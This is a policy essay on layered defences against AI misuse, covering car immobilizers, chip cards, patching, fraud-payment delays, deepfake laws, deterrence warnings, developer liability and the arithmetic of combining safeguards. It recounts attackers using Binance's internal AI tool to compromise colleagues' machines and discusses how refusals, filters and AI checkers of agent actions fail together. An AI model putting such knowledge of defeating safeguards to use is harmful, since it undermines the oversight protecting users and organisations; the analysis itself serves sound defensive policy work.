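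*The effectiveness of vehicle security devices and their role in the crime drop* (Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley, 2011) found that cars with central locking and an immobilizer were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars with no security. This is the most impressive British estimate but also the least reliable, because the secure cars were generally newer and, as van Ours and Vollaard point out, the underlying survey relied on owners who often didn't know whether their car had an immobilizer.

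### Built-in protection and the cars left out

Few drivers would have bought this protection themselves. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90 percent of car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car. Thieves took only about one Dutch car in 200 each year, and people tend to neglect rare risks until they experience one. The same two economists found that built-in security also works for houses. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (2011) reports that a change in the Dutch building code cut burglary in new homes by 26 percent, with no sign that burglars moved to older ones.

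A security fix reaches far fewer owners when they must seek it out, as Hyundai and Kia discovered. Immobilizers were standard on only 17 percent of their 2011 models in the United States, compared with 92 percent for other brands, according to Carrier Management (2024). Thefts rose sharply after a method of stealing the unprotected cars spread on TikTok. In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade that did much the same job as an immobilizer. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports 64 percent fewer whole-vehicle thefts among upgraded cars. HLDI (2025), an insurance research institute, later found 46 percent fewer theft claims of all kinds but more vandalism claims, possibly from failed theft attempts.

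However, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*, only 30 percent of eligible Hyundais and 28 percent of eligible Kias in the insurers' data had the upgrade by December 2023. If 30 percent of cars become 64 percent less likely to be stolen and nothing else changes, total thefts fall by only 19 percent.

Protecting only some targets can also make the unprotected ones worse off. As GM and Ford secured the models thieves targeted most, theft rates rose for Chryslers and Hondas, and by 1994 a quarter of all new vehicles stolen were Chryslers. Farrell thinks this was partly displacement. Australia avoided much of the problem with a national program that fitted immobilizers to older cars too, and thefts of old and new cars fell together.

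### Chip payment cards

A magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data every time, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a thief can't reuse a copied code. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs on a large scale between 2004 and 2006. The banking industry's figures for losses on British cards, in millions of pounds, show how fraud changed.

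| Kind of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 114 | 54 | 50 |
| Internet, phone and mail order | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud, including other kinds | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Losses on lost and stolen cards halved because a thief now needed the PIN. But internet, phone and mail-order fraud more than doubled by 2008, since those purchases required only the details printed on the card. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so displacement can't account for the whole rise. Counterfeiting also increased at first, because British cards still had magnetic stripes, which criminals copied onto fake cards and used in countries whose shops had no chip readers. It fell steeply later, as more countries adopted chips.

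The United States changed over about a decade later, with a similar result. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell by about a fifth between 2015 and 2016, while remote card fraud rose by about a third.

The chip worked, but it protected only one of several ways to spend the same money. A bank makes the same mistake if it secures its app but lets anyone with a convincing voice reset the account by phone, a gap that voice cloning makes easier to exploit.

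### Software patches, logins and proofs

A software maker can protect nearly all its users within weeks if updates install themselves. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared how quickly people updated their web browsers. Within 21 days of a new release, 97 percent of active Chrome users had it, because Chrome updated silently. The figure was 24 percent for Opera, whose users had to install each new version themselves.

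Companies update their systems more slowly, partly because a patch can break something else. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that intruders were known to be exploiting. The security company Mandiant found that in 2023 intruders first exploited newly patched flaws an average of five days after the patch appeared, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. AI models have since become much better at exploiting flaws, so intruders' lead has probably grown. Project Glasswing reported flaws faster than open-source maintainers could fix them, so finding flaws is no longer the main obstacle. Spending more on testing and installing patches would probably prevent more intrusions than searching for more flaws would.

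Patches don't stop an intruder who has a working password. Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a phone or a small physical device. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing useful, no matter how well an AI model wrote the message linking to it. Google's 2019 research found that codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones, while the physical devices stopped every attack of both kinds.

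Teaching people to recognize phishing achieves much less. In an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, trained staff fell for simulated attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Keys, however, don't help once an intruder controls a computer on which someone has already signed in.

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and nobody knows how many remain. A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, because it establishes that a stated property holds for every input the proof covers. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many programs share. Claude first had to patch bugs it found in some of them. Writing such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify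 seL4, the core of an operating system.

Each proof covers only the properties its writer specified. One set of proofs, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. An intruder could still use a stolen password or a different kind of flaw. The proofs are also too recent for anyone to know whether they have reduced intrusions.

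Android offers some indirect evidence that ruling out a class of errors works. Google began writing more of the system's new code in languages that prevent memory errors, and these errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Like protecting new cars, protecting new code had a large effect even though most of the old code was still in place. But these figures measure flaws, and break-ins may not have fallen as much.

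### The Binance theft

An organization's own AI tools also need protection. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes the company's account of the attack, which the FBI blamed on North Korea.

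In June the attackers compromised the computer of an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who did what. In September they approached a second engineer through a job site. After two fake interviews, he downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious software onto his work computer.

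On October 20 the attackers used his computer to reach an internal AI tool, and they used the tool to compromise the machines of two colleagues, including the engineer from June. On those machines they found a credential for installing software on company systems. They used it on October 29, and the wallets sent out the money within about four minutes.

The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). An AI company's identity checks would probably not have helped, because the attackers worked from a real employee's computer with a tool that Binance had approved. Binance itself had to limit the damage by restricting what the tool could reach and what one stolen credential could do. It has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

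Such limits inconvenience honest staff. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra said developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. Binance could more easily add obstacles to outgoing transfers. Ordinary work rarely requires an exchange to send out billions of dollars in four minutes, so a short delay and a second approval for unusually large transfers would cause little disruption.

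### Call-backs and payment delays

The same reasoning applies to fraud that deceives people instead of computers. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-made likenesses of his colleagues. A call-back rule would have required him to end the call and phone the supposed requester on a number the company already had. Employees who follow such a rule don't need to judge whether a face or voice is real, so better fakes don't make the rule less effective.

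Nobody seems to have measured how much call-back rules reduce fraud. The calls take a few minutes per payment, and their obvious weakness is that staff skip them when someone claims to be in a hurry. A payment system that holds the money until a second employee confirms the call should work better than a written policy, for the same reason that fitted immobilizers worked better than advice to drivers.

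Individuals have no finance department, so their bank has to provide the obstacle. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. A delay should work best against a fraudster who poses as a bank employee and relies on panic, because the victim has time to calm down and talk to someone. It should do less against romance scams, whose victims may have believed the story for months and will confirm the payment. There are no reliable estimates of either effect.

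Holding every payment would annoy millions of customers, so banks do better to concentrate on large first payments to new recipients.

### Sexual images

Target hardening does little against fake nudes because the target is a person's appearance. Researchers have built tools that invisibly alter a photograph so that AI models have trouble editing it. The person pictured would have to treat every photograph before anyone published it, including those that friends and schools post, and copies already in circulation would stay unprotected. The alterations may also have no effect on a new model.

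Platforms can make accounts private by default, as Instagram began doing for teenagers in 2024. This keeps strangers from collecting photographs and may reduce extortion. It protects much less against classmates, who are often approved followers and can take photographs themselves. Telling teenagers to stay off social media would burden the victims, and their photographs would still be in the yearbook.

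### Vaccines, detection and clean air

Against a deliberately made pathogen, the nearest equivalent to target hardening is making people harder to infect and outbreaks easier to stop. These measures work however the attacker obtained the pathogen, even if the attacker is a state laboratory that no AI company or DNA supplier could have stopped. They also protect against natural epidemics, which makes their cost much easier to justify.

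Vaccines have the best-measured effect. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. In a later model, a vaccine available within 100 days, the goal of the vaccine funder CEPI, would have saved about 8 million more lives. But a vaccine protects only against the diseases it was made for, and a fast epidemic can spread widely within 100 days.

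Early detection gives the other measures more time to work. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there was diagnosed with paralysis, and offered an extra vaccine dose to all children in the city aged one to nine. No paralytic case followed. But officials already had a test and a vaccine, and there might be neither for a new pathogen.

Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. In a room-sized test chamber, one kind of ultraviolet lamp reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. Results in real buildings have been weaker so far. A randomized trial of ultraviolet units in Australian care homes found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a modest one. People also catch infections in rooms without the equipment, so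 a trial in a few buildings may understate the effect of wide coverage.

Partial coverage is less of a problem here than with cars or payment cards, because protecting one person from infection also protects the people they would have infected. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Vaccination that prevented half of those infections and air cleaning that prevented 40 percent of the rest would reduce the number to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink, though neither measure would be enough alone.

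## Liability, punishment and warnings

A government can punish the person who misuses AI, or make the model's developer or an intermediary, such as a bank or social platform, pay for the harm. Punishment and warnings are meant to deter offenders, while liability may lead companies to add other layers of defense they would not otherwise have chosen.

### Why the chance of arrest matters more than the sentence

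The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), summarizing a 2013 research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reports that the certainty of being caught deters crime far more than the punishment does. Nagin's later *Deterrence* narrows this to the certainty of arrest, as opposed to the severity of whatever follows. These findings contradict the simplest theory of deterrence, in which offenders multiply the chance of being caught by the penalty, so doubling the sentence should deter as much crime as doubling the chance of arrest. One likely reason longer sentences deter less is that many offenders don't know what sentence they would face. Another is that a tenth year in prison seems remote to someone deciding whether to commit a crime tonight.

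Anonymity makes arrest less likely online, and borders can rule it out. In April 2018 police arrested alleged administrators of Webstresser, a large booter, in four countries. *Booting the Booters* found that attacks then fell in the United States and Europe but not in Russia, as one might expect given Russia's approach to extradition. It also found that highly publicized trials and sentences had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and it cites research on dark web drug markets, where sales seem to have risen after a widely reported sentence.

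The chance of arrest differs greatly between kinds of AI misuse. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate usually lives nearby and shares the image through ordinary accounts, so the school or the police can often find him. A fraudster may live in a country whose police have little interest in foreign victims. State-run hackers have even less to fear, since they act on their own government's orders. Someone willing to start an epidemic may not care about prison, but criminal law still lets the police prevent the attack by arresting him while he is preparing it.

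### Warnings to people seeking illegal images

A warning can make an offense seem riskier and remove the excuse of not knowing it was illegal. The best field trials of warnings involve people who look for sexual images of children or similar material.

A team led by Jeremy Prichard ran two of these trials on a real bodybuilding website it had built in Australia and advertised to young men. The site carried fake advertisements for other websites. CrimeSolutions, a US government register of evaluated programs, describes the first trial, in which men clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography. Some went straight to the entrance page, and others first saw one of four warnings. Of the 100 men who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter. Of the 99 men warned that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48 percent tried to enter.

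The second trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. The researchers randomly assigned 528 men to three groups. Sixty percent of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who read a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The figure was 38 percent when the warning also included a short animation of a man being arrested.

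These are large effects for a few lines of text, but the groups were small, and the true difference in the first trial could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percentage points. CrimeSolutions also focused on one of the four warnings, and the warnings about harm had smaller effects that could be due to chance. All four warnings interrupted the men in the same way, so the threat of arrest probably added to the effect of the interruption. The researchers couldn't tell whether the men who turned back went to another site, and for ethical reasons they used legal pornography instead of abuse images.

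Larger studies have examined real searches for abuse images. Google has shown a warning above the results of these searches since 2013. In February 2025 it replaced a message that was mostly about reporting images with one that emphasized consequences and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new message with about 372,000 in five countries where Google never showed a warning. The new message reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 5.0.

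That figure measures the gain from replacing an older warning with a better one, so it doesn't show what a first warning would achieve. It also covers only one session, and someone who came back the next day would count as deterred. Several of the researchers work for Google. Still, the old warning had been appearing about 20 million times a month, so even a small percentage represents many searches.

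Threats work less well where people feel anonymous. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested nine messages over 70 days on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network. The share of warnings that led to a click on a link to help rose from 8.7 percent before the trial to 15.7 percent during it, partly because the new page had a clearer layout. But the share of searches that triggered a warning didn't detectably change. Tor users know that the police can't easily trace them, so Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider threats of tracing less credible there. Ahmia had also been blocking these searches for years, and they had fallen by 58 percent between 2017 and 2024, so the people still making them may have been harder to deter.

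An AI company can make a more credible threat, especially if it has checked its users' identities. It could also run a trial like Prichard's, showing people who ask for a fake nude either a plain refusal or a warning and counting how many try again. Warnings cost almost nothing and barely bother lawful users, so even a small effect would justify them for this offense. They would do little against fraudsters, who already know fraud is a crime.

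### Police advertisements

Many young customers of booters wrongly believe that the services are legal. From late December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought Google advertisements that warned people in the UK who searched for a booter that the services are illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, leveled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. On an index that put both countries at 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

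Most later campaigns didn't reproduce this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using similar countries without advertisements for comparison. Attacks didn't change significantly during five of the campaigns. They rose by 30 percent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese one.

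Home visits by police may have caused the effect credited to the British advertisements. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British police were also visiting young suspects at home during that period. A visit shows a suspect that the police know who he is, so it should deter him more than an advertisement that anyone might see. The later studies could also have missed a real effect, because they grouped attacks by the country of the victim, and many attackers live in a different country.

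The National Crime Agency ran search advertisements again in December 2024, alongside an international operation against booters. The ads cost about $1 to $3 per click, which is cheap enough to keep trying them. Cambridge researchers argue on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that police probably can't eliminate booters, but that it would be a win if teenagers stopped using them and only committed criminals still did.

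Warnings have done little to deter people who are already breaking into computers. In experiments reviewed by Moneva and Leukfeldt, researchers set up computers to attract intruders and showed some of them a warning banner. The banners didn't reduce the number of break-ins, although they seemed to shorten them. Some of the intruders were probably automated programs, which a warning wouldn't deter.

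### Laws on sexual deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first person sentenced under it received 15 years in September 2026. His crimes also included threats of violence against many victims. The Act allows at most two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for one of a minor, so his other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes another prosecution and a warrant to seize two web domains. If Nagin is right, many short sentences would deter more people than one long one.

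Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. This reduces what the offender gains, but only after someone has made and published the image. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the duty covers websites, apps and services that provide a forum for users' content. An app that only returns an altered photograph to the person who uploaded it might therefore fall outside the law. The FTC has nevertheless warned 12 companies offering such tools that they appear to be breaking the law because they give victims no way to request removal.

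Platforms have a strong reason to remove too much. Each violation can cost $53,088, while a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith faces no penalty. Suppose a request has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being valid. If the agency penalized every violation in full, ignoring the request would cost the platform $53 on average, which is more than almost any single picture earns.

Laws against the tools themselves have drawn free speech objections. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026) condemns such apps in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. In June 2026 a bill to create a national process for reporting AI deepfakes passed a Senate committee. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System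 Clears Senate Panel* notes that a few senators had similar concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote.

The table compares the law in late 2026. The date of the European ban on tools comes from Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology news site, and is less certain than the other entries.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a sexual deepfake | Federal crime since May 2025 | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Crime in England and Wales since January 2024 |
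| Making one of an adult without publishing it | Depends on the state | Depends on the country | Crime in England and Wales since early 2026 |
| Removal by platforms | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms must act on reports of illegal content | Platforms must remove illegal content swiftly |
| Tools that undress people | Minnesota's ban, which xAI is challenging | Ban reportedly applies from December 2026 | Government announced a ban in December 2025 |
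| Developer's liability for harm | Mostly state law on negligence and defective products | Strict liability for defective software from December 9, 2026 | Negligence; strict liability uncertain for software |

### What liability would make a developer do

Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law on defective products lies in between, since the victim has to show that the product was unsafe but not that the company was careless.

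Suppose that misuse of a model causes $8 million of harm a year, and that a filter costing $2 million a year would prevent $5 million of it. Under a negligence rule, the company would buy the filter because a court would otherwise find it careless, and victims would bear the remaining $3 million. Under strict liability, the company would buy the filter and pay the $3 million too, which would give it a reason to find further precautions that no court had thought of. It might raise its prices, turn away risky customers, or withdraw the model if the model earned less than the $5 million a year that the filter and damages would cost. Withdrawal could be a loss to society, because lawful users often gain much more from a model than they pay for it.

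Either kind of liability affects a company only if victims can win, and they usually have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, which is again a question of uplift. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so statistics alone would be enough only if AI more than doubled offenders' chance of success. Only then would most successful offenders have failed without it. Some American courts have used this threshold in toxic chemical cases. The novice laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4 times is below the threshold, while Zhang's estimate of 4.2 times for problems on a computer is above it.

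Evidence about the individual case can be stronger than an average. Records of a conversation might show that an offender had failed repeatedly until the model corrected his mistake. But only a company that hosts the model is likely to have such records, and a victim may never learn which model the offender used. The developer can also argue that the offender's deliberate crime caused the harm. Courts may reject that argument if the crime was foreseeable, but it is hard to hold a general-purpose service responsible. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that victims of terrorism couldn't sue Twitter for aiding an attack merely because terrorists had used its ordinary services.

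### Developer liability in late 2026

The best-known American lawsuits over chatbots concern harm to the users themselves. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025 and treated the app as a product for some of the claims. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025.

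Two other cases are closer to misuse because someone other than the user was harmed. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. In January 2026 one of the women whose pictures Grok's users had altered to undress them sued xAI. She would have less trouble proving her case than most victims of AI misuse, because the model made the harmful images and published them on the company's network.

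American legislators have mostly avoided making developers liable for what users do. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm if they had neglected required safeguards. A 2025 California law instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It is also unsettled whether Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text and images that a model generates.

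The EU has gone further with a directive on defective products, which counts software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the link is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The victim still has to show a defect, and courts haven't yet decided whether a model that an offender can trick is defective. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) observed that neither European cybercrime law nor the AI Act directly addressed the criminal misuse of generative AI. The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

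British law gives victims less help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it predates downloadable software and may not cover it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, began a review in 2025.

### The British reimbursement rule

The strongest evidence about making companies pay comes from banks. Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, up to £85,000 per claim in total. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the industry objected.

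Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023.

| | 2023 | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scam payments, as a yearly rate | About £350 million | About £275 million |
| Scam payments per month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
| Share of lost money that firms repaid | 54% | 65% |

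The values in the first row follow from the reported fall of 21 percent, or £73 million a year. They are lower than the £460 million that consumers lost in 2023, mainly because the evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within six months.

Firms improved their monitoring of outgoing transfers, gave customers more specific warnings, and set up specialist teams to talk to people who seemed to be in the middle of a scam. They also looked harder for accounts that fraudsters used to receive money, and some began delaying suspicious payments. One firm told the evaluators that the rule was the main reason for its investment and that its losses were about half what it had forecast. By contrast, the regulator's earlier policy of publishing each large bank's fraud figures doesn't seem to have changed how banks prevented fraud.

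The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. They argue that the rule caused at least part of the fall in fraud because fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand, where the rule gave the strongest new incentive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. The firms' own accounts of why they invested are more persuasive. Fraud might have increased without the rule, in which case the estimate is too low.

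Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. The evaluation also provides little evidence on investment scams, which victims can take 18 months to report. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded more claims in 2025. The PSR explains that UK Finance counts claims when a bank closes them, so many of those scams began before the rule.

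Reimbursement could have made customers careless, but the evaluators found no evidence that it did. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule. The PSR (2026) reports that in the 18 months to March 2026, firms rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care. They repaid 88 percent of the money lost to scams the rule covers, or £316 million. The evaluation's repayment rate is lower, at 65 percent, because it includes scams the rule doesn't cover.

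Frontier Economics estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million a year. Lawful customers sometimes faced more delays and questions, but the evaluators found little evidence of serious harm to them.

The rule spares victims the kind of proof that makes lawsuits against developers so hard. They don't have to show that the bank was careless, which model the fraudster used, or that he used one at all. Banks also have licenses to protect and can see the payment before it leaves. But the social platforms where many scams begin don't share the cost of reimbursement, so they have less reason to act.

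### Whether liability deters misuse

Making companies pay for misuse reduces it only when they respond by adding another layer of defense, such as a filter, an identity check or a delay. The penalties in the US policy on DNA orders work similarly, by giving universities a reason to supervise what their researchers buy. Liability does not itself deter offenders, because a fraudster keeps the money whether or not a bank repays the victim. British banks recovered only 16 percent of the value of the claims they had to reimburse.

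Advocates of liability accept this and regard it as the main advantage. A company knows its own systems better than a legislator does, so it can choose the cheapest precaution and change it as offenders adapt. British banks chose different measures, and those that had previously done the least made the largest changes. Liability also compensates victims, which is valuable even if liability prevents nothing.

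Overblocking is a more serious objection to liability for AI companies than it has been for banks. A bank that delays a payment can release it the next day, but a model that refuses a biologist's question may be useless to him. A liable developer pays for the misuse it misses and loses only a little revenue for each lawful request it blocks, so it will tend to block too much. Advocates of liability reply that a negligence standard can take the harm to lawful users into account. Lawmakers could also protect from liability companies that follow a list of recognized precautions, although the list can become outdated and give companies no reason to do more.

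Liability is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. A developer with $50 billion could pay for only 5 percent of the damage from a $1 trillion engineered epidemic, so liability would give it too little reason to prevent one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring insurance and awarding extra damages after smaller incidents that could have been much worse, which would make companies pay for part of the risk in advance. But the extra damages depend on smaller incidents occurring and reaching a court, and insurers have little experience pricing the risk of a deliberately made pathogen.

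Liability is hard to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models, because a court can't easily collect damages from those with no local office or assets. If only domestic developers face large claims, some users will switch to foreign models with weaker safeguards.

Advocates answer that the law can instead reach local companies that host such models, import them or build products on them, as the EU directive does with importers. This could work for the largest models, which need a host, but not for smaller ones that people run on their own computers. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

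## Combining the layers and ranking them

A government or company that wants to reduce misuse can rarely afford better filters, faster patches, wider order screening and more fraud investigators all together. To choose among them, it has to estimate how much harm each layer prevents after offenders adapt, how much of that harm another layer would have prevented anyway, and what lawful users lose. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is cited.

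### Harm prevented after switching

Suppose a layer at first blocks a share *b* of the harm from one kind of misuse. A share *s* of the blocked offenders then switch to something else, and the substitute does *r* times as much harm as the original would have done. The net reduction in harm is

*b*(1 − *sr*)

In this formula, *r* compares the substitute with the original method, so it is the inverse of the *r* in the earlier estimates. If a model makes an offender twice as successful as he would be without it, *r* is 0.5 here.

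Suppose a filter blocks 80 percent of the harm, but 70 percent of the blocked offenders switch to a model that lets them do half as much harm. The filter then reduces harm by 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 52 percent. If a rival releases a model that lets them do 95 percent as much, the reduction falls to about 27 percent. The filter's owner couldn't detect this change from its own records, because the filter would still block as much as before.

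The formula can also show where more effort would help. With the better rival model available, a perfect filter would raise the reduction only from 27 percent to about 33 percent. If the company kept its current filter but made the rival model harder to find, so that 50 percent of blocked offenders switched instead of 70 percent, the reduction would rise to 42 percent. An AI company in this position might prevent more harm by persuading competitors to adopt similar safeguards than by improving its own.

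A block can also increase harm. If 70 percent of the blocked offenders moved to something 1.5 times as harmful, *sr* would be 1.05 and total harm would rise by 4 percent.

For a pathogen, *r* depends on what the blocked offender switches to. If he finds an equally good AI model, *r* is 1 and the block achieves nothing. If he gives up on biology and uses a conventional weapon, *r* is close to zero. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated innovations. That makes a move to simpler weapons plausible, though the few people who specifically want an epidemic may be the exception.

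### Why blocked attempts are a poor measure

Companies can easily count the attempts they block, but the count is a poor measure of how much harm they prevent. Suppose casual offenders make 95 percent of the attempts to misuse a model and cause 40 percent of the harm, while determined offenders account for the rest. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of the casual offenders' attempts and 20 percent of the determined offenders' attempts would block 95 percent of all attempts (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20) but prevent only 52 percent of the harm (0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.20).

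Switching widens the gap, because determined offenders are more likely to find a good substitute. Suppose 30 percent of the blocked casual offenders switch to something half as harmful, while 90 percent of the blocked determined ones switch to something 90 percent as harmful. The net reduction is then about 36 percent, nearly all from casual offenders who gave up.

A company that tries to raise its count of blocked attempts may also make the wrong improvements. Stopping the last 1 percent of casual attempts would add almost one percentage point to the count but only 0.4 points to the harm blocked. Stopping 30 percent of determined offenders instead of 20 percent would add half a point to the count but 6 points to the harm blocked. Even allowing for switching, the improvement against determined offenders would prevent about three times as much harm as the one against casual attempts.

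The share of harm the same safeguard prevents would depend heavily on the offense. If casual offenders caused 80 percent of the harm, as they might with fake nudes, the safeguard would prevent 83 percent of it. If they caused only 5 percent, as they might with pathogens, it would prevent 24 percent. In both cases the company could truthfully report that it had blocked 95 percent of attempts.

### When layers fail together

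If two layers each let 20 percent of offenders through, and they fail independently, only 4 percent get past both. This is the main argument for layering. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers without stating how much protection each one adds, and that the arithmetic needs correcting when the layers do not fail independently.

The correction can be large. Suppose each layer alone lets through 20 percent of offenders. A defender who assumes the layers fail independently would expect 4 percent to get past both. But if 80 percent of those who pass the first layer also pass the second, 16 percent get past both.

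*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that nuclear safety principles require independent layers so that no "common cause failure" can defeat several at once. Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models also make overlapping errors. When researchers combined the answers of five models by majority vote, they got less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

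Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same pattern in safeguards for AI agents. Two AI checkers that each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions together missed 5.2 percent, nearly five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. When fixed rules were combined with one AI checker, the miss rate was close to what independence would predict.

Layers that work in different ways can still fail together, because people who are good at getting past one obstacle are often good at getting past others. Suppose 90 percent of offenders are casual and each layer lets 10 percent of them through. The other 10 percent are determined, and each layer lets 90 percent of them through. Either layer alone lets 18 percent of all offenders through. Both together let 9 percent through, compared with the roughly 3 percent you would get by multiplying the two 18 percent rates.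 Nine out of ten of the offenders who pass both layers are determined.

The table gives rough judgments about particular pairs.

| Pair of layers | Likely to fail together? | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and a filter on the same model | Yes | A harmful request that resembles ordinary work |
| Refusals at two AI companies | Yes | Gaps that similar training leaves in both models |
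| Identity checks at an AI company and at a bank | Often | A stolen identity |
| Software checks on DNA orders and checks on customers | At careless suppliers | A supplier that does neither properly |
| Biology filters and DNA order screening | Less often | A state program with its own scientists and supplies |
| Patches and phishing-resistant sign-in | Less often | An intruder who already controls an employee's computer |
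| Refusals to make sexual images and quick removal of them | Less often | A platform that runs the image tool and tolerates the results |

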